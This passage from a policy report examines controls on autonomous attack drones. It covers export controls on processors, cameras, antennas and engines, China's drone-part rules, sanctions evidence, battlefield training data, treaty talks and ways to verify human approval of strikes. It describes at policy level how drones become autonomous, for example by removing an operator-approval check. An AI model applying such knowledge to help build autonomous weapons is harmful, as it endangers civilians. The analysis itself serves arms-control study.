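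There is much less evidence of Chinese processors in weapons. Even the builders of the V2U, who used mostly Chinese parts, chose an Nvidia module. Ukrainian publicity focuses on Western parts, so Chinese processors may be more common than the published finds suggest.

Software probably explains much of Nvidia's appeal. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion on a forum for robot developers, a user reports that Jetson prices have risen by 50 to 100 percent across the range. The user calls Jetson's software and support the most mature, but asks what others have switched to and lists processors from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as well as the Raspberry Pi. At the higher prices, an Orin NX that launched at $600 would cost $900 to $1,200. A Russian drone builder faces the same choice and also pays a smuggler's markup. To switch, an engineering team has to spend some time converting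 the detector and rewriting the programs around it, but it doesn't have to repeat that work for every drone.

### Cameras and jam-resistant antennas

Although software can only find what the camera records, ordinary image sensors are too widely available to control. The V2U has one from Sony, but phone makers buy billions of similar sensors a year, and several Chinese companies produce them.

Thermal cameras form images from heat and are useful at night or against camouflage. US export rules already set a performance threshold for them, with lighter controls on uncooled cameras that record no more than 9 images a second. At that rate, a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 2.2 metres between images, which makes steering harder, but the camera is still fast enough for a building inspector looking for heat leaks. This threshold matches military usefulness more closely than a chip's TOPS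 rating does.

But Western governments don't control the supply. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drone makers rely on cheap Chinese thermal sensors, largely because they lack affordable or accessible Western ones. Russia is very unlikely to have worse access to Chinese sensors than Ukraine, which has Western allies.

Russian builders use Chinese cameras. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports a Chinese-made Honpho TS130C-01 camera from the jet-powered Geran-4. HotHardware places the same model in the S-71M missile, apparently because it mixed up two entries in the same announcement.

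Prices also suggest that Russia can get cameras easily. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia pays suppliers outside China only a minimal premium for the tier of priority goods that includes digital cameras, but a significant premium for the tier that includes optical components. Good lenses may therefore be harder to get than cameras, though each tier also contains many unrelated products, such as ball bearings.

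Jam-resistant satellite antennas are more specialised. They have several receiving elements, and their electronics combine the elements' signals so that whatever arrives from the jammer's direction cancels out. In principle, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel *n* − 1 jammers, so one with four elements can cancel three.

Civilian demand for these antennas is small and comes mostly from surveying, shipping and aviation, so controlling them would disrupt little ordinary trade. But Russia makes its own, the Kometa, from electronic parts that are much harder to control than a finished antenna, and Iran also has one. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* reports that the MS001 carried the Iranian Nasir system, whereas Gwara Media named an antenna from the Canadian company Tallysman. The two reports may describe different parts of one system.

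A drone that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored maps needs such an antenna less. If Western governments managed to block antennas, Russia would have more reason to put a processor in every drone, and if they blocked processors, antennas would become more valuable. Restricting both at once would do more damage than the effects of the separate controls suggest.

### Motors, batteries and engines

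A drone can't fly without motors, batteries and a flight controller, though these parts don't make it autonomous. Small electric motors need strong permanent magnets, and China makes about 90 percent of the world's supply. RUSI (2025) describes China as dominant in magnets, sensors and older types of chip, and says production elsewhere is emerging slowly. Most lithium-ion battery cells also come from China.

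Flight controllers are easier to replace. The software is free, the main chip is an inexpensive microcontroller, and any company that assembles circuit boards can make one. Chinese makers lead mainly because they charge low prices and produce large numbers.

All these parts have large civilian markets. Electric bicycles use the same kinds of battery cell, and hobby aircraft use the same motors. A government could hardly license each sale, and a customs officer who found a crate of small motors would have no reason to suspect they were meant for weapons.

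Customs officers are much more likely to notice engines for long-range drones than processors. A Shahed's piston engine weighs about 15 kilograms and has few civilian uses. The engines for 15,000 Shaheds, about five months' supply at the rate of early 2026, would weigh more than 200 tonnes, while 15,000 bare Jetson modules would weigh less than one tonne. Each drone also needs an engine, whether or not it has a computer that can recognise a target.

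### How China has used its controls

China is the country best placed to restrict drone parts, and it has tightened its rules in steps. It restricted exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kilograms in June 2023, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. In September 2024 it added flight controllers, carbon frames, motors, radio modules and navigation cameras. China said it wanted to keep its drones out of the war in Ukraine, and both sets of rules formally applied to Russia as well as Ukraine. CSIS finds this explanation unconvincing because China kept supplying Russia with semiconductors and drone engines.

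China has also used its position in disputes unrelated to Ukraine. In October 2024 it stopped battery sales to Skydio, the largest American maker of commercial drones, which then had to ration batteries. RFE/RL reports that Skydio had won a contract from the Taiwanese government. Skydio had spent years building a supply chain outside China, but losing this one part still limited its production. RFE/RL also reports that other Chinese producers cut or stopped deliveries of motors, batteries and flight controllers to the United States and Europe. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites such cases as evidence that China has leverage it could use in a conflict over Taiwan, but does not claim that China has already coerced anyone.

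Ukraine's imports are the best measure of these controls' effect. FDD reports that China supplied about 97 percent of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value in the first year of the war and 89 percent in the first half of 2024. The drop is small, and the 2023 controls clearly did not stop the trade. The later figure predates the September 2024 controls on parts. These shares also don't measure volume, which grew enormously as Ukraine built more drones.

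Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route*, citing the German outlet ntv, reports that China later began blocking NATO countries from passing drone parts on to Ukraine. Ukraine responded by making more parts itself and finding other suppliers. Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* reports that Ukraine had drastically reduced its dependence on China by October 2026, though some essential parts remained hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost. That summer Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from EU rules so that it could buy Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes the exemption as a waiver of procurement rules.

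Russia faced no comparable tightening of controls before late 2026. RUSI reports that China tightened its controls toward Ukraine while the flow of drone components to Russia grew. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026), China's share of the restricted technology that Russia obtains is nearly 90 percent, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

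China's newest rules could change this. Since 18 November 2026 exporters have needed licences for certain drone engines, electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules. BlackSeaNews, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the rules also cover jet engines and autopilots. Some of the engines go into the Shahed drones that Russia assembles at its Alabuga plant. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China and said Ukraine had given it details of the components and their makers. He also noted that some critical parts remained outside the rules.

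China can still approve any of these exports, as the title of *Licensed, not banned* (Vivdych, 2026) indicates. The rules took effect less than three weeks ago, so there are no trade data yet on whether Russia is getting fewer engines. If China enforces the rules strictly, they could reduce the number of Shaheds more than any Western control on processors has. If it issues licences freely, the rules will mainly give Chinese officials a record of the trade and a way to stop it later.

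### The case that denial helps

Supporters of denial can concede that Russia gets most of what it wants and still argue that it pays more, waits longer and accepts worse parts. In a war that consumes thousands of drones a month, this reduces the number Russia can use.

Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, find that the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when it bought from countries that had imposed no sanctions. They conclude that sanctions were effective in limiting Russia's access to these goods. In related work on exports from 26 sanctioning and 14 other countries between 2018 and 2023, they find that Russia replaced some, but not all, of the goods it had lost.

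A little arithmetic shows where higher prices matter. Suppose a restricted part makes up a share *s* of a weapon's cost, and its price is multiplied by *k*. A fixed budget then buys

1 / (1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

times as many weapons as before. Take a $3,000 drone with a $600 module, so that *s* is 0.2. If the module's price quadruples, the same money buys 37 or 38 percent fewer drones. If the price rises by half, it buys 9 percent fewer. For a $300,000 missile with the same module, even a fourfold price costs the buyer less than 1 percent of the missiles.

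A builder who avoids the cost by using a weaker processor, or none, may get a drone that misses more targets or loses track of them when jammed. If controls also make motors, cameras and antennas more expensive, *s* includes most of the drone's cost, and a 50 percent markup would cut the number of drones a fixed budget can buy by nearly a third.

### The case that denial speeds substitution

Opponents reply that every restriction creates demand for substitutes. Ukraine is their best example. It lost reliable access to Chinese parts, had strong reasons to replace them and made substantial progress within a few years. China now has less influence over Ukraine's drone production than it did in 2022.

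Trade data show the same process on the Russian side. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) find that countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products. Russia's import prices rose 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022, but the switch in suppliers did not cause the increase, because the new suppliers were cheaper than the old ones. Risinger and Hilgenstock give the example of static converters, which change one form of electrical power into another. European countries and China each supplied a substantial part of Russia's static converter imports in 2021, and by 2025 China's share was 95 percent.

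Opponents can add that a successful switch to another processor is permanent. Once a Russian company has converted its software to a Chinese chip, Nvidia can no longer refuse to supply the company, check its distributor or trace its chips by serial number. Western investigators would also lose some of their best evidence about how the parts travel.

Substitution is often incomplete, though. China's share of Russia's imports of parts for radar and transmission equipment rose from 39 percent before the war to 81 percent in 2025, but the value of those Chinese exports fell by more than half, and the total trade became much smaller. A rising Chinese share can therefore mean that Russia replaced its lost imports, or only that other suppliers stopped selling to it.

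The argument about incentives is also weaker for embedded processors than for motors or data center chips. Rockchip and Horizon developed their chips for tablets and cars, markets far larger than Russia's drone industry, and would have done so without any sanctions on Russia. Controls on Jetsons instead speed up the conversion of Russian software to those chips. If one team can do that in a few months, the controls create a few months of scarcity. Russian builders were still installing Nvidia modules in 2026, more than four years after the ban. This could mean that the scarcity has lasted longer, or equally that smuggled modules were cheap enough to make the switch unnecessary.

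On balance, denial is worth continuing for Russia, where the ban already exists and does little extra harm to civilian users. That does not justify extending it to embedded processors worldwide, which would burden every robotics company and give Chinese chip makers new customers.

### The parts compared

The table rates each part on the four tests. Engines and finished antennas score highest, but restricting them would reduce the number or accuracy of long-range drones without affecting whether software chooses the target. Processors and cameras matter most for that choice and are among the hardest parts to control.

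| Part | Suppliers | Substitutes | Visibility of diversion | Burden on civilian trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded processors | Many | Good, once engineers convert the software | Low, except for bulk orders | High: robots, cameras, farm machines |
| Advanced chip factories | About half a dozen | Older processes suffice for small detectors | High for the factory's customers, low after that | Low with the transistor exemption, very high without it |
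| Ordinary image sensors | Several, with huge output | Very good | Very low | Very high: phones and cars |
| Thermal cameras | Moderate number, several Chinese | Good from China | Moderate | Moderate: firefighting, building inspection |
| Jam-resistant antennas | Few | Russian and Iranian models, navigation by camera | Moderate for antennas, low for their parts | Low for antennas, high for their parts |
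| Shahed-type engines | Few, with Chinese makers important | Uncertain | High, because of their weight | Low |
| Small motors and magnets | Many motor makers, magnets mostly Chinese | Emerging slowly outside China | Low | High: appliances, tools, hobby aircraft |
| Batteries | Mostly Chinese | Limited at the same price | Low | Very high: electric bicycles, tools |
| Flight controllers | Many, mostly Chinese | Good and easy to copy | Low | Moderate: civilian drones |

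## Controlling data, software and the decision to use force

The capability chain has three non-hardware links: the labelled images used to train a detector, the finished software, and the decision to let that software use force.

### Battlefield images

Good military images may be scarcer than the chips that process them. Public photo collections contain many pictures of trucks, but very few of trucks under camouflage nets, taken from 100 metres up with a cheap analogue camera. An army gets such pictures by flying over its enemy. People who can tell one armoured vehicle from another then have to label each picture, and the pictures become less useful when the enemy changes its camouflage.

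The largest known collections are in Ukraine. OCHI, a Ukrainian nonprofit system, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, and its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. Raw footage still has to be labelled. One frame a minute would yield 120 million images, and labelling them by hand at 30 seconds each would take a million hours.

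In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let its allies train AI on this kind of data. The ministry said partners would train their models on a Ukrainian platform without direct access to the underlying databases. This protects the images better than handing out copies would, but partners still end up with detectors trained on them, and those detectors are easy to copy.

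Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend regulating military datasets and explicit weapons research, but not civilian hardware and AI models. Such a rule would burden few civilians, since a delivery company has no use for thermal images of howitzers. The main holders of these images are governments that already want to keep them secret. But the rule would do nothing about the armies with the most footage, including Russia's, which has been filming the same war from the other side. Controls on data would mainly restrict countries at peace and armed groups without a large drone force of their own.

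Controls on data would also work only for targets that armies hide, because pictures of other targets are easy to get. Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset named after the Chinese term for Aegis, the American naval air-defence system, was publicly available online. It has only about 600 images, which show radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Whoever assembled it did not need access to a battlefield, because warships are large, belong to a few well-known classes and spend weeks in harbours where anyone can photograph them. A detector trained on so few images might fail in fog or at an unfamiliar angle, but nobody could now make pictures of destroyers scarce. The same is true of airfields, refineries and the propane tanks on the target list that investigators reported finding after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

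### Small files and open release

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. YOLOv8n, the small public detector behind much of Ukraine's drone vision, has 3.2 million parameters. At two bytes each, the file takes up

3.2 million × 2 = 6.4 million bytes,

or 6.4 megabytes, about as much as two phone photographs. The 128-gigabyte drive in Russia's V2U drone could hold 20,000 copies. A language model with 400 billion parameters would need 800 gigabytes at the same precision. Over a connection of 10 megabits a second, the language model would take more than a week to copy and the detector about five seconds. A company that guards a large model can watch for a transfer of that size, but a 6-megabyte file looks like any email attachment.

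It is too late to restrict access to the public detectors, because Ultralytics publishes their weights and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Its standard licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code, but a Russian weapons factory can safely ignore that condition. Open release also removes most legal control, since US export rules generally do not apply to published software.

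A government can still control what a developer adds and keeps private, such as weights fine-tuned on battlefield images. American law already does this on the basis of purpose. Software made specifically for a weapon counts as a munition, and its exporter needs a licence however little computing went into it. In January 2020 the Commerce Department went further and controlled a civilian tool by its function. Software specially designed to train neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images now needed a licence for export to any country except Canada. The definition described what the software did, including the graphical interface in which a user marks examples, and did not mention computing power. Officials can therefore write a rule based on function, though anyone could still download free tools that did similar work.

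The framework of January 2025 returned to a compute threshold. It controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that keeping a model from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. The Commerce Department dropped the framework two days before companies had to comply.

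This control would never have applied to a drone's detector. Training YOLOv8n took about a hundred million times less computing than the threshold, and the model was exempt anyway because Ultralytics had published it. A lower threshold would still have left published models exempt. To close that exemption, a government would have to forbid researchers to publish object detectors, which are also used in cars, on farms and in hospitals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count such restrictions among the harms that an autonomous arms race could do to civilian research.

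### Where the treaty talks stand

A rule on use avoids these difficulties because it applies to the strike, whatever hardware and software the weapon contains. The main forum for such a rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

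The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments wanted a stronger outcome. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

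The text weakened over the last two days. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from a pro-treaty point of view. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by half past three, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

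The change of verb matters less than the bitterness over it suggests, because even a full negotiating mandate would have required consensus on the final text, and Russia or the United States could have blocked the treaty in 2028. The more serious loss is that states did not commit to any content. They do have a draft to work from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the expert group's September report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not fully reflect the progress states had made. Løvold calls the same report heavily watered down.

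Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. Members can also leave such a treaty when following its rules starts to put them at a disadvantage. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

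### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the Geneva Conventions, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In a working paper for the expert group, it recommends adding to the draft a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and a rule that limits other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026).

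The term "military objective by nature" comes from the law of war. A tank is one because it has no civilian purpose. A gas station that fuels army trucks can become a military objective through its use, but nobody can see that from its shape. Detectors recognise shapes, so the ICRC's rule would limit autonomous weapons to the objects whose appearance best indicates that they are military objectives.

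The two rules are demanding when applied to known cases. They would permit the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source, to attack an air-defence battery's radar but not an airport's. They would prohibit the strike on Zaporizhzhia if software picked the propane tank, even if the Russian army could show that Ukrainian forces bought fuel there. Ukraine's reported "Terminator mode", which attacked anything in an area, including soldiers, would break both rules. The ban on targeting people would also apply to products already on the market. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found at least 14 loitering munitions whose specifications suggested they could follow or attack individuals on their own.

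Of the rules, the second would affect armies most. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine drive civilian pickups and vans, which are military objectives only when used for military purposes. A commander could still attack them, but a person would have to choose each one, and jamming often prevents that.

The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. She added that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot be held legally responsible for an unlawful attack. Someone who accepts only the legal argument could allow autonomous weapons whenever a named commander stays responsible for the area, the time and the kinds of target. The moral argument would rule this out for attacks on people.

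### The objections to a treaty

Jurist reports that Russia contends the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The legal claim is partly right. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, so NPR overstates when it says that these weapons will remain "unregulated" for two years. But the law was written for human decisions. It does not specify how long a drone may search without supervision, or how certain its software's identification of a target must be before it attacks, and states that think the answers are obvious should be able to write them down with little difficulty.

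The United States prefers voluntary norms and proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. It had already opposed a UN resolution on military AI that mostly provided for discussion. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation saw the resolution as a step toward global governance of military AI. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

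The American position would be more persuasive if the United States had accepted the voluntary norms on offer. In February 2026, a summit in Spain produced a non-binding declaration on military AI. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, but neither the United States nor China did. A government can reject one text and sincerely want another, but so far there is no sign that making a text optional is enough to win American support.

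Both positions stem from a fear that a state that keeps a treaty may lose battles to an enemy that cheats. Drones that need no radio link are most valuable where jamming is heaviest. A treaty would address that fear only if members could detect cheating.

### What US policy requires

National policies already restrict some of these weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander who sends a weapon to look for tanks in a defined area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

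Most of the directive concerns preparation. The armed forces must test the hardware and software, and operators need training and doctrine that explain what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The controls must also be "readily understandable to trained operators" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

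The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. When the outlet examined the policy, no weapon appeared to have gone through the review, so either none had needed it or those that did had received waivers. Congress has since required the secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's summary of the law.

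The requirements may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by early September and, as CSIS notes, a review every year after that. Annual revision suits the pace of the technology, but it can loosen the policy as quickly as tighten it. The policy also binds only the American military.

### Verifying that a person decided

If a drone already has a detector, a programmer can turn terminal guidance into autonomous target selection by removing the check for the operator's approval, without changing the processor, camera or detector. A programmer can also add a time limit, so that the drone attacks unless the operator objects within, say, five seconds. A person supervises that drone while the radio link works. If the link is jammed, the operator's objection cannot reach the drone, and it becomes autonomous without any change to its software.

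Inspectors could read and test the software before use, then record its cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. Later they could use the fingerprint to check that a drone still carried the approved version. But once the inspectors leave, a crew can load different software in minutes. The decisive setting may also be in a mission file that legitimately changes with every flight. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, so inspecting even one in a thousand would have meant 2,000 inspections. And no army at war would let a rival's inspectors read its targeting code, because they would learn how to fool it.

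Inspection works much better when an army checks its own suppliers, because the army owns the drones, can demand the code and wants accurate results. American weapons testing and Ukraine's trials of terminal guidance are both examples.

The operator's ground station could keep a log of each attack, since it survives and the drone usually explodes. If the drone armed its warhead only after receiving an approval message with the operator's digital signature, the ground station could store that message with the time and the picture the operator saw. A military prosecutor could then establish who approved a strike on an ambulance, for example, and what was on the screen.

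Such a record shows only that someone pressed a button. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly describes a person who presses "go" with little insight into what the system is doing or why. The time between the picture and the approval would help show whether the operator checked each target, because someone who approves forty in a minute cannot be checking them. Logs are still weak evidence for a treaty, because the state under suspicion keeps them, holds the signing keys and could fabricate a perfect set afterwards.

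Wreckage is the only one of these sources that the other side controls. It is also abundant. Suppose that investigators can read the memory in one of every 20 wrecks of a certain type. The chance that they can read at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

A state might hide a single autonomous attack, but it would have trouble hiding a weapon it used every week, unless it encrypted every unit properly. Russia apparently failed to do that at Zaporizhzhia.

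Investigators' conclusions depend on how the rule is worded. A requirement of human control is hard to check in a wreck, because any approval would have happened somewhere else. A missing antenna, as at Zaporizhzhia, suggests only that nobody could intervene late in the flight. To check the ICRC's ban on targeting people, investigators would have to find the part of the program that decides which categories to attack. A detector's file normally lists the categories it recognises, but finding "person" on that list doesn't show that the drone targets people. "Person" is one of the 80 categories in the COCO training set, so a builder who starts from a public detector gets it automatically, and a careful builder might use it to make the drone avoid people.

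A treaty would therefore have to rely mostly on evidence gathered after attacks, often by the victims. Such evidence would come too late to prevent a first use, and an accused state will dispute it. It could still expose a pattern of violations if independent laboratories get access to the wrecks.

### Defining a weapon by its effects

Gupta and Reddie reject compute as a measure of danger and instead count an AI system as weaponized on either of two grounds, "intentional employment or objective immediate capability". Employment means that an actor deliberately misuses the system, and capability means that it could do serious harm at once or after minor changes, whatever its developer intended. The definition covers harm to people's bodies or minds or to digital systems, a lopsided advantage in a conflict, and substantial help toward any of these. It exempts systems that would need substantial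 retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone might adapt to find military targets.

This approach comes from the law of war, which judges a weapon by its effects and foreseeable use. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, requires states to review the legality of each new weapon before they use it.

To apply the definition, Gupta and Reddie would have the government run continuous tests of dangerous abilities. Each benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. A military one might use xView, a public collection of labelled satellite images, and score how well a system recognises targets when its sensor is degraded or an enemy is jamming it. The tests would cover all three ingredients of AI:

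- Compute: a chip maker that wanted an export licence for a new platform would first lend it to the evaluators.
- Data: a company with a large private dataset intended for training generative AI would submit a representative sample.
- Algorithms: academics and trusted third parties would try to build the best possible systems from these resources.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would design the tests, which would run at an isolated government computing facility. If the results showed that a dangerous task had become possible on weaker chips or with better data, the government would change its controls.

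A factory might use a small object-detection model to recognise people and forklifts, so that a robot arm stops when somebody comes close. A soldier could copy the same file, unchanged, onto a drone whose software steers toward whatever the model marks.

Judging by employment leads to the correct conclusion that the soldier has weaponized the software and the factory has not. But a regulator would learn of the misuse only once the drone was flying. The capability test is supposed to catch danger earlier, but it is hard to apply here because connecting the detector to a free tracker and autopilot is a modest change. If software that needs only a modest change counts as weaponized, the factory's software already does, along with every public detector. Otherwise, the soldier can use the software without ever meeting a restriction.

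The exemption for retraining has a similar problem. Fine-tuning a small detector on 10,000 pictures takes about half an hour on one graphics card, so hardly any retraining is substantial when measured by computation. Collecting 10,000 labelled pictures of camouflaged tanks is much harder. The exemption makes sense if "substantial" refers to the data, in which case the crop monitor stays exempt for anyone who lacks such pictures.

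Benchmarks could separate such cases. On blurred images of vehicles under nets, the factory's detector would probably fail and one trained on Ukrainian footage might pass, which would give a regulator grounds to control only the second. A compute threshold could not distinguish the two, because the files are the same size and took similar amounts of computing to train. Benchmarking does not work for easy targets such as people in the open, whom ordinary detectors are good at finding. A benchmark that included them would flag software in cars and doorbells, and one that left them out would miss some of the worst uses.

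The tests would not make hardware controls workable either. If they showed that a $70 accelerator was enough for dangerous targeting, a chip threshold low enough to cover it would also cover every modern phone. Gupta and Reddie would let the government respond with software controls instead, but those don't work for anything already published.

Gupta and Reddie would require that a new product not "materially increase risk" to be approved. Software that improves in small steps could pass every time. YOLO26 scores 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than its predecessor, and five such steps would add 8 to 14 points. A gain of 14 points would cover most of the present gap between the smallest and largest models. Researchers rewarded for building the best target-recognition system would also develop new systems of this kind, and a secure facility cannot keep them from remembering how they did it. Gupta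 and Reddie acknowledge other risks, including that developers will tune their products to the tests and that a central evaluator will favour those with privileged access.

The proposal seems more promising for finished weapons than for components. An Article 36 review of a drone examines the detector together with its target list, radio link and approval rule, so reviewers don't have to consider what a factory might do with the same file. An army could run the benchmarks on each new version of the software, so that it knows how often the drone mistakes a delivery van for a military truck before a commander decides whether to release it over a town.
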